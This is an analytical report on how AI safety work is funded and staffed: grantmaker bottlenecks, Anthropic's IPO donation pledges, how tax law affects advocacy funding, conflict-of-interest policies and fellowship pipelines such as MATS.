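The main complaints are about how long grant decisions take. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told applicants that a round takes six to eight months. Applicants normally need a speculation grant first, which is a smaller, faster award from one of a group of people SFF trusts to approve them. This group approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait for the full round.

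An evaluator from the 2026 round harshly criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had estimated 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took far longer, and the evaluator read none of the roughly 200 applications in full. Some scores did not match what evaluators believed. One colleague's numbers implied that no applicant could make good use of more than about $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of them after the evaluator questioned this. Nobody was responsible for following an organisation from one year to the next. The evaluator still guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget.

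SFF staff replied that evaluators only had to skim most applications and form opinions on 50. They also thought a shorter form would attract more careless applications. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who worked on the same round, found the specific criticisms valid but was more positive overall. Mowshowitz has been an SFF evaluator four times and still felt he had far too little time.

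Oliver Habryka started the platform Lightcone Commons in 2026 to use the S-process without the delays. According to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, it will run a round every three months, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. They receive 2% of the money they direct, which pays for their time but also rewards them for attracting more money. The platform takes another 3%.

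Several funders can share the cost of a grant on the platform. If one wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000. With equal budgets, the first pays $50,000 in total and the second $100,000. This partly addresses what Manifold Markets' *How to spend 100x more on safety* calls "funder chicken", where each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. A funder can still pretend to be less interested than it is, though Mowshowitz thinks such tricks would be obvious to the other participants.

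### The shortage of grantmakers

In November 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators for technical safety, who evaluated over $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each. The team had tripled within a year, and its grants had risen from $40 million. Its members thought each dollar still achieved about as much as before. If they were right, many good projects had gone unfunded because nobody had time to evaluate them.

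Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants full time. Someone who had just left Coefficient made this rough estimate in about 20 minutes in March 2026. Including managers and advisers, the estimate is 70 to 90. If the listed funders gave $1.8 billion in 2026 and the number of evaluators stayed the same, each evaluator would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million.

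*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from Coefficient in May 2026, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It adds that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money usually stays in an account for another year. Coefficient had already closed a call for proposals on AI governance so that its staff could spend more time creating new projects.

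The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF evaluator, found this hard to believe. SFF recruits people for a month or two, and they manage to give away millions. Alexander could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million well. He argued that either evaluation is easy and Coefficient should be able to do it, or it is hard and SFF is doing damage.

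Coefficient replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. The organisation may want other donors or be waiting for its turn, or Coefficient may have funded it recently and have no time to check whether it now needs more. Some projects would do good, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires. Coefficient also said that finding a founder for a new organisation takes far more time than answering an application.

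Alexander's objection still partly holds. Only some of these reasons are about a lack of staff, and an organisation that believes money is sitting idle could choose to investigate less and accept more mistakes. Coefficient has moved in this direction by cutting approval steps. But lighter checks would not help where there are no promising applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says this is the case for most of the work Coefficient would like to see, such as policy advice in important countries that the field has neglected. The field is short of founders as well as grantmakers, and grantmakers spend much of their time looking for founders.

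### Coefficient's call for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving asked for competitors, which is unusual for a dominant funder. It said it could typically offer other donors projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

One reason is that Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff think are excellent. At the end of 2024, Todd listed what it had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups from the rationalist community such as MIRI. Todd guessed that organisations of these kinds could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In an SFF round where Todd was an evaluator, they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider some right-of-centre policy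 work again, and Moskovitz is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons' first round.

The source of the money can also matter as much as the amount. A conservative group is more persuasive when conservatives fund it, and a European group when Europeans do. Many organisations want less than half their income to come from any one source. If Good Ventures will give such a group only as much as all its other donors combined, each dollar from a new donor allows the group to accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

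Coefficient also wanted others to catch its mistakes. It admitted it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety research had become as AI improved. The Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research.

The "2 to 5 times" figure comes from people who were trying to recruit donors and did not publish their calculation. If it is roughly right, the field's money is badly distributed. A donor free to fund anything would move money from less useful projects to more useful ones until an extra dollar did equal good everywhere. Part of the gap is nobody's fault, since Good Ventures cannot become a European or conservative donor.

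### The money from Anthropic

Much more money may become available. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offering price of $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). That is about 200 times what all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Each $10 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion.

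Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out the terms of this and two other sources of money:

| | Size | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding, and they cannot sell some of the shares for up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for grants |
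| Employees' gifts and company matching | About $23 billion pledged and $53 billion in matching, at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |

Anthropic has already transferred the 5% to the fund, which it owns. It may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge.

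The co-founders can change their minds because they have only made a public promise. They have not signed the shares over to a charity or made a contract that a court could enforce. Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

The delay comes from a lockup, an agreement that stops insiders from selling large numbers of shares soon after a company goes public. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but it could end earlier, after the company reports first-quarter results. The co-founders' lockup can last until November 2027, though they may be able to sell some shares in the spring. Even then, employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

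Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare hope for a share, and some of Anthropic's first gifts went to a food bank and other local causes in San Francisco. But even 5% of the co-founders' $112 billion, spread over ten years, would give AI safety groups $560 million a year, about as much as the listed funders gave in 2025.

The field has relied on a large new source of money before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was making large grants, and people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. The exchange collapsed within months, leaving more groups than before to compete for the remaining money. Anthropic's shares are a much sounder asset, but a new organisation that hires staff in expectation of gifts in 2027 still depends on donors keeping their promises and on the share price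 holding up.

Coefficient Giving is expanding its grants now to prepare for new donors. It argues that organisations take time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. If the new donors are slow or choose other causes, Coefficient will have helped build organisations that only it can afford to fund.

### Does one large funder coordinate the field or spread its mistakes?

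A dominant funder sees most of the applications, so it can notice things that small funders cannot, such as two groups planning the same study or a problem nobody is working on. It can also keep a record of how organisations perform. Coefficient's hiring appeal mentions private information that counted against some of SFF's grantees, and asks whether SFF's evaluators would have funded them if they had known more.

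The drawback is that one misjudgement can affect the whole field. The trade-off depends on which kind of mistake is worse. To use invented numbers, suppose a funder wrongly rejects 20% of good projects and wrongly accepts 5% of harmful ones.

| | Good projects that nobody funds | Harmful projects that somebody funds |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 5% |
| Three funders who judge independently | 0.8% | 14% |
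| Three funders who always agree | 20% | 5% |

For most research, the left column matters more and several independent funders are clearly better, because the worst a bad study usually does is waste money. The right column matters more for plans that could damage everyone, such as a reckless campaign or a new company that trains frontier models, and there is a case for making funders consult each other before backing one.

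The known mistakes of the past few years are mostly of the first kind. Coefficient was too slow to fund technical research, and whole categories of organisation lost most of their potential income when Good Ventures changed its mind about funding them. Both mistakes would have done less harm if Good Ventures had been one of ten funders of similar size. However, known mistakes are a biased sample, because there is no public record of the harmful projects that Coefficient quietly turned down.

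Funders can also coordinate without merging. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shared many applicants with another programme, Lightspeed Grants, so SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account to avoid accidentally double-funding anyone. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its evaluators would have funded with more money, and any donor can use the list. Coordination does not always work. One critic of SFF complained that its evaluators pay too little attention to what Good Ventures will do. If SFF gives $500,000 to a group that Good Ventures would have funded fully, the main effect is to save Good Ventures $500,000.

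More donors will not bring more independence if they all take the same advice. Coefficient advises many of the other donors and refers some of them to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Grantmakers also tend to have similar backgrounds. The hiring appeal named four people whom Coefficient had recruited early in their careers, and a reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Anthropic's employees may make donors' thinking more uniform, since many of them presumably share the company's view that technical research at the frontier can make AI safe. They also have a financial interest in that view, and legal limits on charities already steer donations away from lobbying.

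A single donor can pay for several independent opinions. Tallinn does this by giving money to evaluators who disagree and letting each back a favourite. Coefficient could do the same on a larger scale. With a tenth of its 2026 budget, it could give ten outsiders $10 million each and let them fund projects its own staff had rejected.

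## How donors' legal limits and interests steer the work

A donor who pays for several independent opinions may still fund mostly research. American tax law lets donors deduct gifts to a research charity but not to a lobbying group, and grantmakers are more cautious about campaigns than about studies. Many of the field's newest donors also own shares in an AI company, so they could lose money if a campaign to restrain the industry succeeds.

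### What a tax deduction is worth

Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3) charity. Under a rule that took effect in 2026, Americans cannot deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give, here $25,000. The donor can deduct the other $975,000. In the top tax bracket, each deducted dollar saves at most 35 cents of federal tax, so the donor saves up to $341,250 and the gift costs at least $658,750 after tax. With the maximum saving, it costs the donor the same as a $658,750 gift to a 501(c)(4), which brings no deduction.

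For anyone in that bracket with an income of *I*, a gift of *G* above the 0.5% floor costs

*G* − 0.35 × (*G* − 0.005 × *I*).

The lobbying group is therefore the better choice for this donor only if a dollar does at least 1.52 times as much good there. The difference disappears for small gifts. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction, because gifts totalling up to 0.5% of income are not deductible.

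The difference is larger for people whose wealth is in shares, such as Anthropic's founders and staff. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains that donors who give shares to charity can deduct the full market value and avoid tax on the gain. If the $1 million consists of shares that cost almost nothing, and federal tax would take 23.8% of the proceeds of a sale, the donor gives up $762,000 in after-tax proceeds. The deduction saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs $420,750. Giving shares to a 501(c)(4) also avoids tax on the gain but brings no deduction, so for the same $420,750 the donor could give it about $552,000 in shares.

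Employers' matching programmes can increase the difference further, because they often exclude 501(c)(4) groups. The last row below includes a hypothetical match for charities only, at the three-for-one rate that Anthropic offers its longer-serving staff.

| Gift | Charity receives | Cost to the donor | A 501(c)(4) would receive, at the same cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,000,000 | $658,750 | $658,750 | 1.5 |
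| Shares that cost almost nothing | $1,000,000 | $420,750 | $552,000 | 1.8 |
| The same shares with a three-for-one match | $4,000,000 | $420,750 | $552,000 | 7.2 |

An employee in the last position would have to think lobbying more than seven times as effective as research before choosing it.

Institutions face tighter limits than individuals. A private foundation can support a 501(c)(4) only for non-partisan activities, and it must follow a special procedure to check how the group spends the money. Most foundations avoid these requirements by giving to charities instead. Donors have already received a tax deduction for money in a donor-advised fund, and that money must serve charitable purposes, so many of these funds will not give to 501(c)(4)s at all. Foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching together provide roughly 38% of American giving.

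Donors can therefore limit their choices without noticing. For example, an Anthropic employee who moves shares into a donor-advised fund has largely ruled out using them to fund lobbying before choosing a recipient.

### How far tax law explains the shortage of lobbying money

In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, $36.6 million to Redwood Research and $25.6 million to BlueDot. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several funders. The CAIS Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying that year, less than a hundredth of Redwood's grant, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the federal government.

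These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, but adjusting them would still leave a large gap. The grants may pay for more than one year of work, and the $310,000 covers only one group's lobbying, not the rest of its budget or the lobbying of similar groups. The technology companies also lobby about taxes and trade, not just AI.

The law also allows charities to lobby more than they do. A charity that opts for a fixed spending limit can spend $310,000 a year on lobbying once its budget reaches about $3.2 million, and the maximum of $1 million once its budget reaches $17 million. A large research nonprofit could legally have spent three times as much on lobbying as the CAIS Action Fund did.

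Some 501(c)(3) groups, including MIRI and PauseAI US, already spend much of their effort on advocacy. Most of them were short of money in early 2026, with MIRI a possible exception, even though donors can deduct their gifts and foundations can give to them freely. In November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups of both legal forms as very underfunded. Gates founded one such group and is not neutral, but the shortage among charities suggests that tax law is not the main obstacle and that many funders are reluctant to pay for advocacy whatever its tax status.

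Critics of the imbalance have sometimes overstated it. One count, based on a search for the word "policy", found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025. It missed grants of more than $1 million each to GovAI, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Center for a New American Security and others. All of these recipients seem to be charities, and most do analysis or journalism. Coefficient therefore spends a good deal more on policy than the count implied, but perhaps not much more on lobbying. Its one prominent grant to a 501(c)(4) was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

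Political funding has grown since then. Gage puts spending in the 2026 midterms by AI safety and populist super PACs at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry side. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to the advocacy group Public First Action. Most of this money is for elections and public education, so it may not help a small group that wants to hire two more lobbyists.

### The Center for AI Policy

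The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), one such group, worked in Washington for about two years and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It wanted Congress to require licences for advanced AI, have independent auditors evaluate the systems, and give the government emergency powers. Because this was ambitious, it also drafted milder bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and companies' safety planning. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, about four a week, and more than 150 staffers came to its eight briefings.

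Former staff are the main source for what this achieved, and they admit they don't really know. In three cases congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power or to protect its officials' financial independence. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman whom it had endorsed, later sent AI chief executives a letter about their security commitments that echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. These are signs of access to lawmakers, and perhaps of some influence. It is hard to say what they would have led to, because CAIP hoped to be well placed when Congress was later ready to act.

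CAIP also made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only some of these problems. The staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. A funder who knew this had good reason to refuse CAIP a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP, but no other large grantmaker did.

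### Three researchers for every advocate

CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought the problem went beyond one organisation. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that this ratio was backwards. His reasons were that policy ideas do not spread by themselves and that most governance research is too abstract to help a legislator. He thought a congressional staffer might have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, barely enough to skim the headlines, so a careful paper is useless to that staffer unless someone turns it into a short request and keeps repeating it.

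By this estimate, the United States had fewer than 60 full-time advocates in AI governance. McAleese's lists, which include 79 FTEs in advocacy worldwide, are broadly consistent with this. One of Green-Lowe's former colleagues thought a ratio of five researchers to one advocate was more realistic. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a more recent essay, puts the ratio at about 3.6 to one for AI safety in the United States.

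Advocates seem to get an even smaller share of the money. Less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, meaning lobbying and similar work by 501(c)(4) groups. The real share is probably higher, because funders do not publish every political gift. The best guess was about 2.5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. If the funders listed in the previous section gave 2.5% of their $554 million in 2025 to direct advocacy, that would be about $14 million.

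The two estimates measure different things. The three-to-one ratio covers only governance, while the money estimate is a share of everything the field spends, including technical research. The money estimate also leaves out protests and public education by charities. Neither shows what the right amount of advocacy would be. A small team of lobbyists can use the work of many researchers, so a field with more researchers than advocates is not necessarily unbalanced. Green-Lowe's better argument is that one more advocate would now achieve more than one more researcher, which could be true at almost any ratio.

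### Why funders hesitate to pay for advocacy

Funders had two main worries about groups like CAIP. One was that if a congressional staffer has half an hour a year for AI and spends it with a poorly prepared advocate, a better one might not get a meeting. The other was that advocacy could do lasting harm, by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or by creating a bad regulator that Congress never gets round to abolishing.

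CAIP's defenders reply that lawmakers' attention can grow. Representative Bill Foster spoke at an event where CAIP had researchers demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities to congressional staff, and he has since gone to other AI safety events. But Foster was interested enough to accept the first invitation, so his case is weak evidence about staffers who have never heard of the subject. The reply is more convincing for public campaigns, which can lead voters to write to an office that would otherwise ignore AI. A private meeting with one group may still leave less time for another.

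The worry about lasting harm is stronger, and it can justify a high bar even for a funder who likes advocacy. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-run group would do one unit of good and a badly run one two units of harm. A funder should then fund a group only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being well run. The harm could fall on every other group in the field, as with the unilateralist's curse.

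The required chance depends on what would happen without the grant. If AI will become a partisan issue anyway, a clumsy group adds less harm. If that harm is only half a unit, a one-in-three chance of a well-run group is enough. CAIP tried to reduce the danger by building relationships in both parties. After it closed, the 2026 push in Congress for a ban on superintelligence came mainly from progressive Democrats, so keeping one advocacy group small did not keep party politics out of the issue. No one can know whether a larger CAIP would have made things better or worse.

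Other habits of funders are harder to justify. In 2025 the major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy. They tended to favour projects with quick, concrete results, but a lobbyist may spend years getting to know a lawmaker's office before a useful bill comes along. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* criticises funders for treating repeated advocacy as redundant. A second study of the same question may add little, but a lawmaker who hears the same warning from five groups is more likely to believe it.

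CAIP's own failures are enough to explain its closure, so the case is weak evidence that funders are biased. Advocacy groups with different leaders, styles and legal forms have also struggled to raise money, which is better evidence because they are unlikely to have all made CAIP's mistakes. Funders worried about clumsy advocates could also train better ones, but in 2025 there were more than ten fellowships for AI safety researchers and none that prepared people to go directly into advocacy.

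### Donors who work for AI companies

Anthropic's employees and founders may soon give away far more than the field's existing donors do. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* described the worry that these gifts will favour work that suits the company. According to the article, evaluators, alignment researchers and groups that design practical rules were likely to do well, while PauseAI and MIRI would probably receive little.

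This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Employees who share Anthropic's view of safety will sincerely prefer nonprofits that share it too, and they often know the people who run them. Owning shares also makes it easier for them to find reasons against a halt. Nonprofits hoping for donations may soften their criticism before they receive any money.

The conflict is most direct for the organisations that check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy recommends that outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company examine its safety claims. But Holden Karnofsky noted that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from shareholders.

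So far the prospect of money has not kept many critics quiet. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent people in AI safety openly turned against Anthropic shortly before it went public in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". However, most Anthropic employees cannot sell their shares until 2027, and organisations may find it harder to speak out after receiving a large gift than while hoping for one.

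Employees may also disagree with each other about where to give. By March 2026 Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to four candidates who supported AI safety regulation, so these donors are willing to pay for rules that bind their own industry. This is fairly weak evidence that they give independently of their employer, because Anthropic also supports such rules. A substantial gift from its staff to a group that wants to stop frontier training would be stronger evidence.

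### PauseAI US's accusation against Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks a conflict of this kind has already affected grants. She says that in 2023 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave her nonsensical reasons for not supporting a pause. Transformer quotes her public accusation that Coefficient does not fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

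Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario in influential positions at Anthropic. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also had a large stake in the company. Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns.

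Moving the shares largely removed the chance of private profit from them, but the couple still have an interest in Anthropic's success, since a higher share price gives them more to spend on causes they care about. Coefficient has a similar interest in its other holdings. In October 2026 it promised a malaria charity future equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If those investments do badly, fewer people may get mosquito nets. Even an entirely unselfish funder in that position could hesitate to support a campaign that would shrink the industry.

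Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the general charge. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and added that Coefficient had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argued that philanthropy should help build guardrails for AI because government moves slowly and companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. He was not answering Elmore, and the interview did not cover why Coefficient has turned down groups that want a pause.

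A simpler explanation for the refusal is that Coefficient may share other grantmakers' caution, or disagree with a pause. Most large grantmakers other than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoid blunt advocacy about extinction, and many of them have no comparable connection to Anthropic. SFF does not fit the accusation well, because it has supported both CAIP and PauseAI US even though its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation and has criticised Dario Amodei.

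A funder could still be biased in a subtler way, by hiring people who already trust AI companies and then following their honest advice. Elmore's evidence for her claim is a set of relationships and a pattern of grants, which would look much the same if Coefficient's staff had independently concluded that a pause was a bad idea. Coefficient could partly answer the claim by publishing its reasons for refusing to fund the main groups that want a halt. Letting someone with no ties to Anthropic review those refusals would help more.

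PauseAI US has survived without money from Coefficient, funded by SFF, the Future of Life Institute and others. It had three staff and a planned budget of about $440,000 for 2026, and hoped to raise $1 million. The refusal may therefore have affected how quickly it grew more than whether it survived.

### The case for letting insiders give

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry. They work on it every day and know it better than anyone else. An engineer who has seen a model cheat in training may recognise a good research proposal that an outside grantmaker would miss.

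This defence works best for technical research. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone a good judge of a lobbying campaign, and it may make them a worse judge of whether their employer should be allowed to continue. Wenar himself warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry faces some accountability. Donors could also share what they know by advising an independent grantmaker and letting it decide which evaluators and critics to fund.

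### Rules on conflicts of interest

METR has tightened its rules on donations as the sums have grown. In an earlier appeal for donations, its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR had told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". In practice it was usually stricter, and it had turned down some donations. By November it had stopped accepting donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

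The words "at their direction" matter because an employee who uses a donor-advised fund does not technically make the final gift. Employees' money may still reach METR indirectly, since METR accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview's, and an AI company employee could contribute to such a fund without choosing METR.

Apollo Research has chosen almost the opposite arrangement. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should charge for their work, as in older industries. Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee, which cannot depend on the result. It refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular answer, but an evaluator may still worry that a harsh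 report will lose it the next contract.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, also does paid work for companies. It ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and evaluated models for xAI in 2025. It publishes a list of these clients and says it does not lobby. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees.

In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from people who work at frontier AI companies. The lack of a policy matters more for a group whose research these donors like and whose advice lawmakers trust than for MIRI, whose calls for a halt are unlikely to attract many such donors.

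Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires all staff who investigate grants to list their relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers may then tell the investigator to inform whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. Coefficient argues that close ties to the field can also be useful, because they give staff context that outsiders lack. These rules should stop someone from quietly funding a friend. They offer less protection against a belief that most of the staff share, and they do not cover what the main donors own.

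Strict rules on donations can put an organisation at a disadvantage if others do not adopt them. METR competes with AI companies for researchers and has to raise enough to pay them well. It has managed so far, but a smaller evaluator that turned down the same gifts might shrink while a less careful rival grew. Donors with no stake in an AI company could reduce this risk by giving first to evaluators that refuse money from people with such a stake.

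## How people move between training programmes, nonprofits, companies and government

METR and the AI companies it evaluates want to hire the same researchers, many of whom started on charity-funded programmes. A typical recruit takes a free introductory course, spends a few months on a fellowship, and then applies to companies, nonprofits and government bodies at about the same time.

### From a first course to a first job

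The course is often run by BlueDot Impact, whose courses are online and take 25 to 40 hours. Most people start with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. According to *About us* on BlueDot Impact's website, the organisation had 400 participants in 2022 and trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total has now passed 10,000, so more than 5,000 people must have joined in 2025 and 2026.

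BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of all 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, more than twice the number of staff McAleese counted at AI safety organisations worldwide in 2025. Either the 25% applies to a much smaller group, or many of the roles are outside those organisations, for example in biosecurity.

Someone who wants to do research may then apply to MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors for three months. For the summer 2026 programme, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest, and mentors ranked those who got through. Offers went to 6.4% of applicants interested in experimental work and 3.8% of those interested in policy and strategy,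 although many people applied for both. In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of its applicants.

Other fellowships are even harder to get into. Pivotal, a London programme, typically accepts around 3% of applicants, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the rate for Anthropic's fellowship at about 2% in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

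These programmes are not very good at predicting which applicants will do well. MATS (2026) compared past applications with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows, and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. This is partly because most of the people admitted had good scores, which left little variation to compare with the ratings. Even so, some of those rejected would probably have done as well as some of those accepted.

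Programmes could lose fewer promising applicants by cooperating. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests that they keep a shared database of promising applicants they rejected, or let someone who narrowly missed one fellowship go straight to an interview for another. Some programmes already do this informally. It would take little effort, and many application forms already ask for permission to share details with other employers.

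### Where the fellows go

Programmes report impressive results, but each figure covers a different group.

| Programme | Reported result | Group it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Course graduates |
| MATS | 80% working in AI safety or security | Alumni who graduated before 2025 |
| MATS | 75% working in AI alignment, transparency and security | Alumni from before 2026 |
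| Horizon Fellowship | 100% placed | People already chosen as fellows |

The 80% comes from *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, an advert published when MATS had 527 alumni. The 75% comes from the MATS website and includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job. Kidd's version of the figure also included independent researchers who live on grants. More than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and METR, according to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, which gives no separate number for the companies.

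These percentages don't measure how much a programme changed people's careers, because a fellowship that accepts one applicant in eighteen would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV and 24 with professional connections, but people who were doing well were more likely to answer.

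The route into government is different because the fellowship itself is usually the first job. Horizon places experts in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). More than 80 fellows have taken up placements since 2022, and Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort. A large majority of alumni stay in policy and public service, according to Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, but this could include jobs unrelated to AI. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, that older programme placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026. Its fellows also work on subjects such as privacy and energy.

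Government posts are closed to many people who train for AI safety work. Some posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most require living in a particular capital city.

### Many applicants and too few people to supervise them

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow who had just co-founded Apollo Research, argued that the field needed more organisations. Apollo's first hiring round had attracted far more capable people than it could employ. Hobbhahn guessed that the field had twice as many suitable people as posts, counting only those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor.

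Existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ these people, and independent research on short grants was too insecure for most people with families. Hobbhahn therefore wanted funders to give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, little would be lost, because most of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety. Hobbhahn answered the objection that there were too few mentors by saying that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that many good mentors had company jobs in which they taught hardly anyone.

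Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts which kinds of people the field most needed, and 19 replied. The respondents ranked information security experts first, followed by academics in computer science or machine learning and promising doctoral students. The survey reflects quick answers from one well-connected circle, mostly people whom staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism already knew.

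There are now even more junior researchers. Zurek expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If the organisations on McAleese's lists kept growing at the fitted rates, they would add about 300 posts a year, or one for every seven or eight graduates. This ratio exaggerates the shortage of jobs, because some people complete several fellowships and others go to universities or to companies' growing safety teams. But the shortage helps explain why well-trained recruits can still spend months looking for work.

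Employers nevertheless complain that they cannot find the people they need. Kidd says hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and the work, but that applicants fall short of their standard. The standard is high because each new junior researcher needs supervision. Managers at OpenAI may have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and Kidd knew of one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. Managers with that many reports want someone who needs little help and can soon supervise others.

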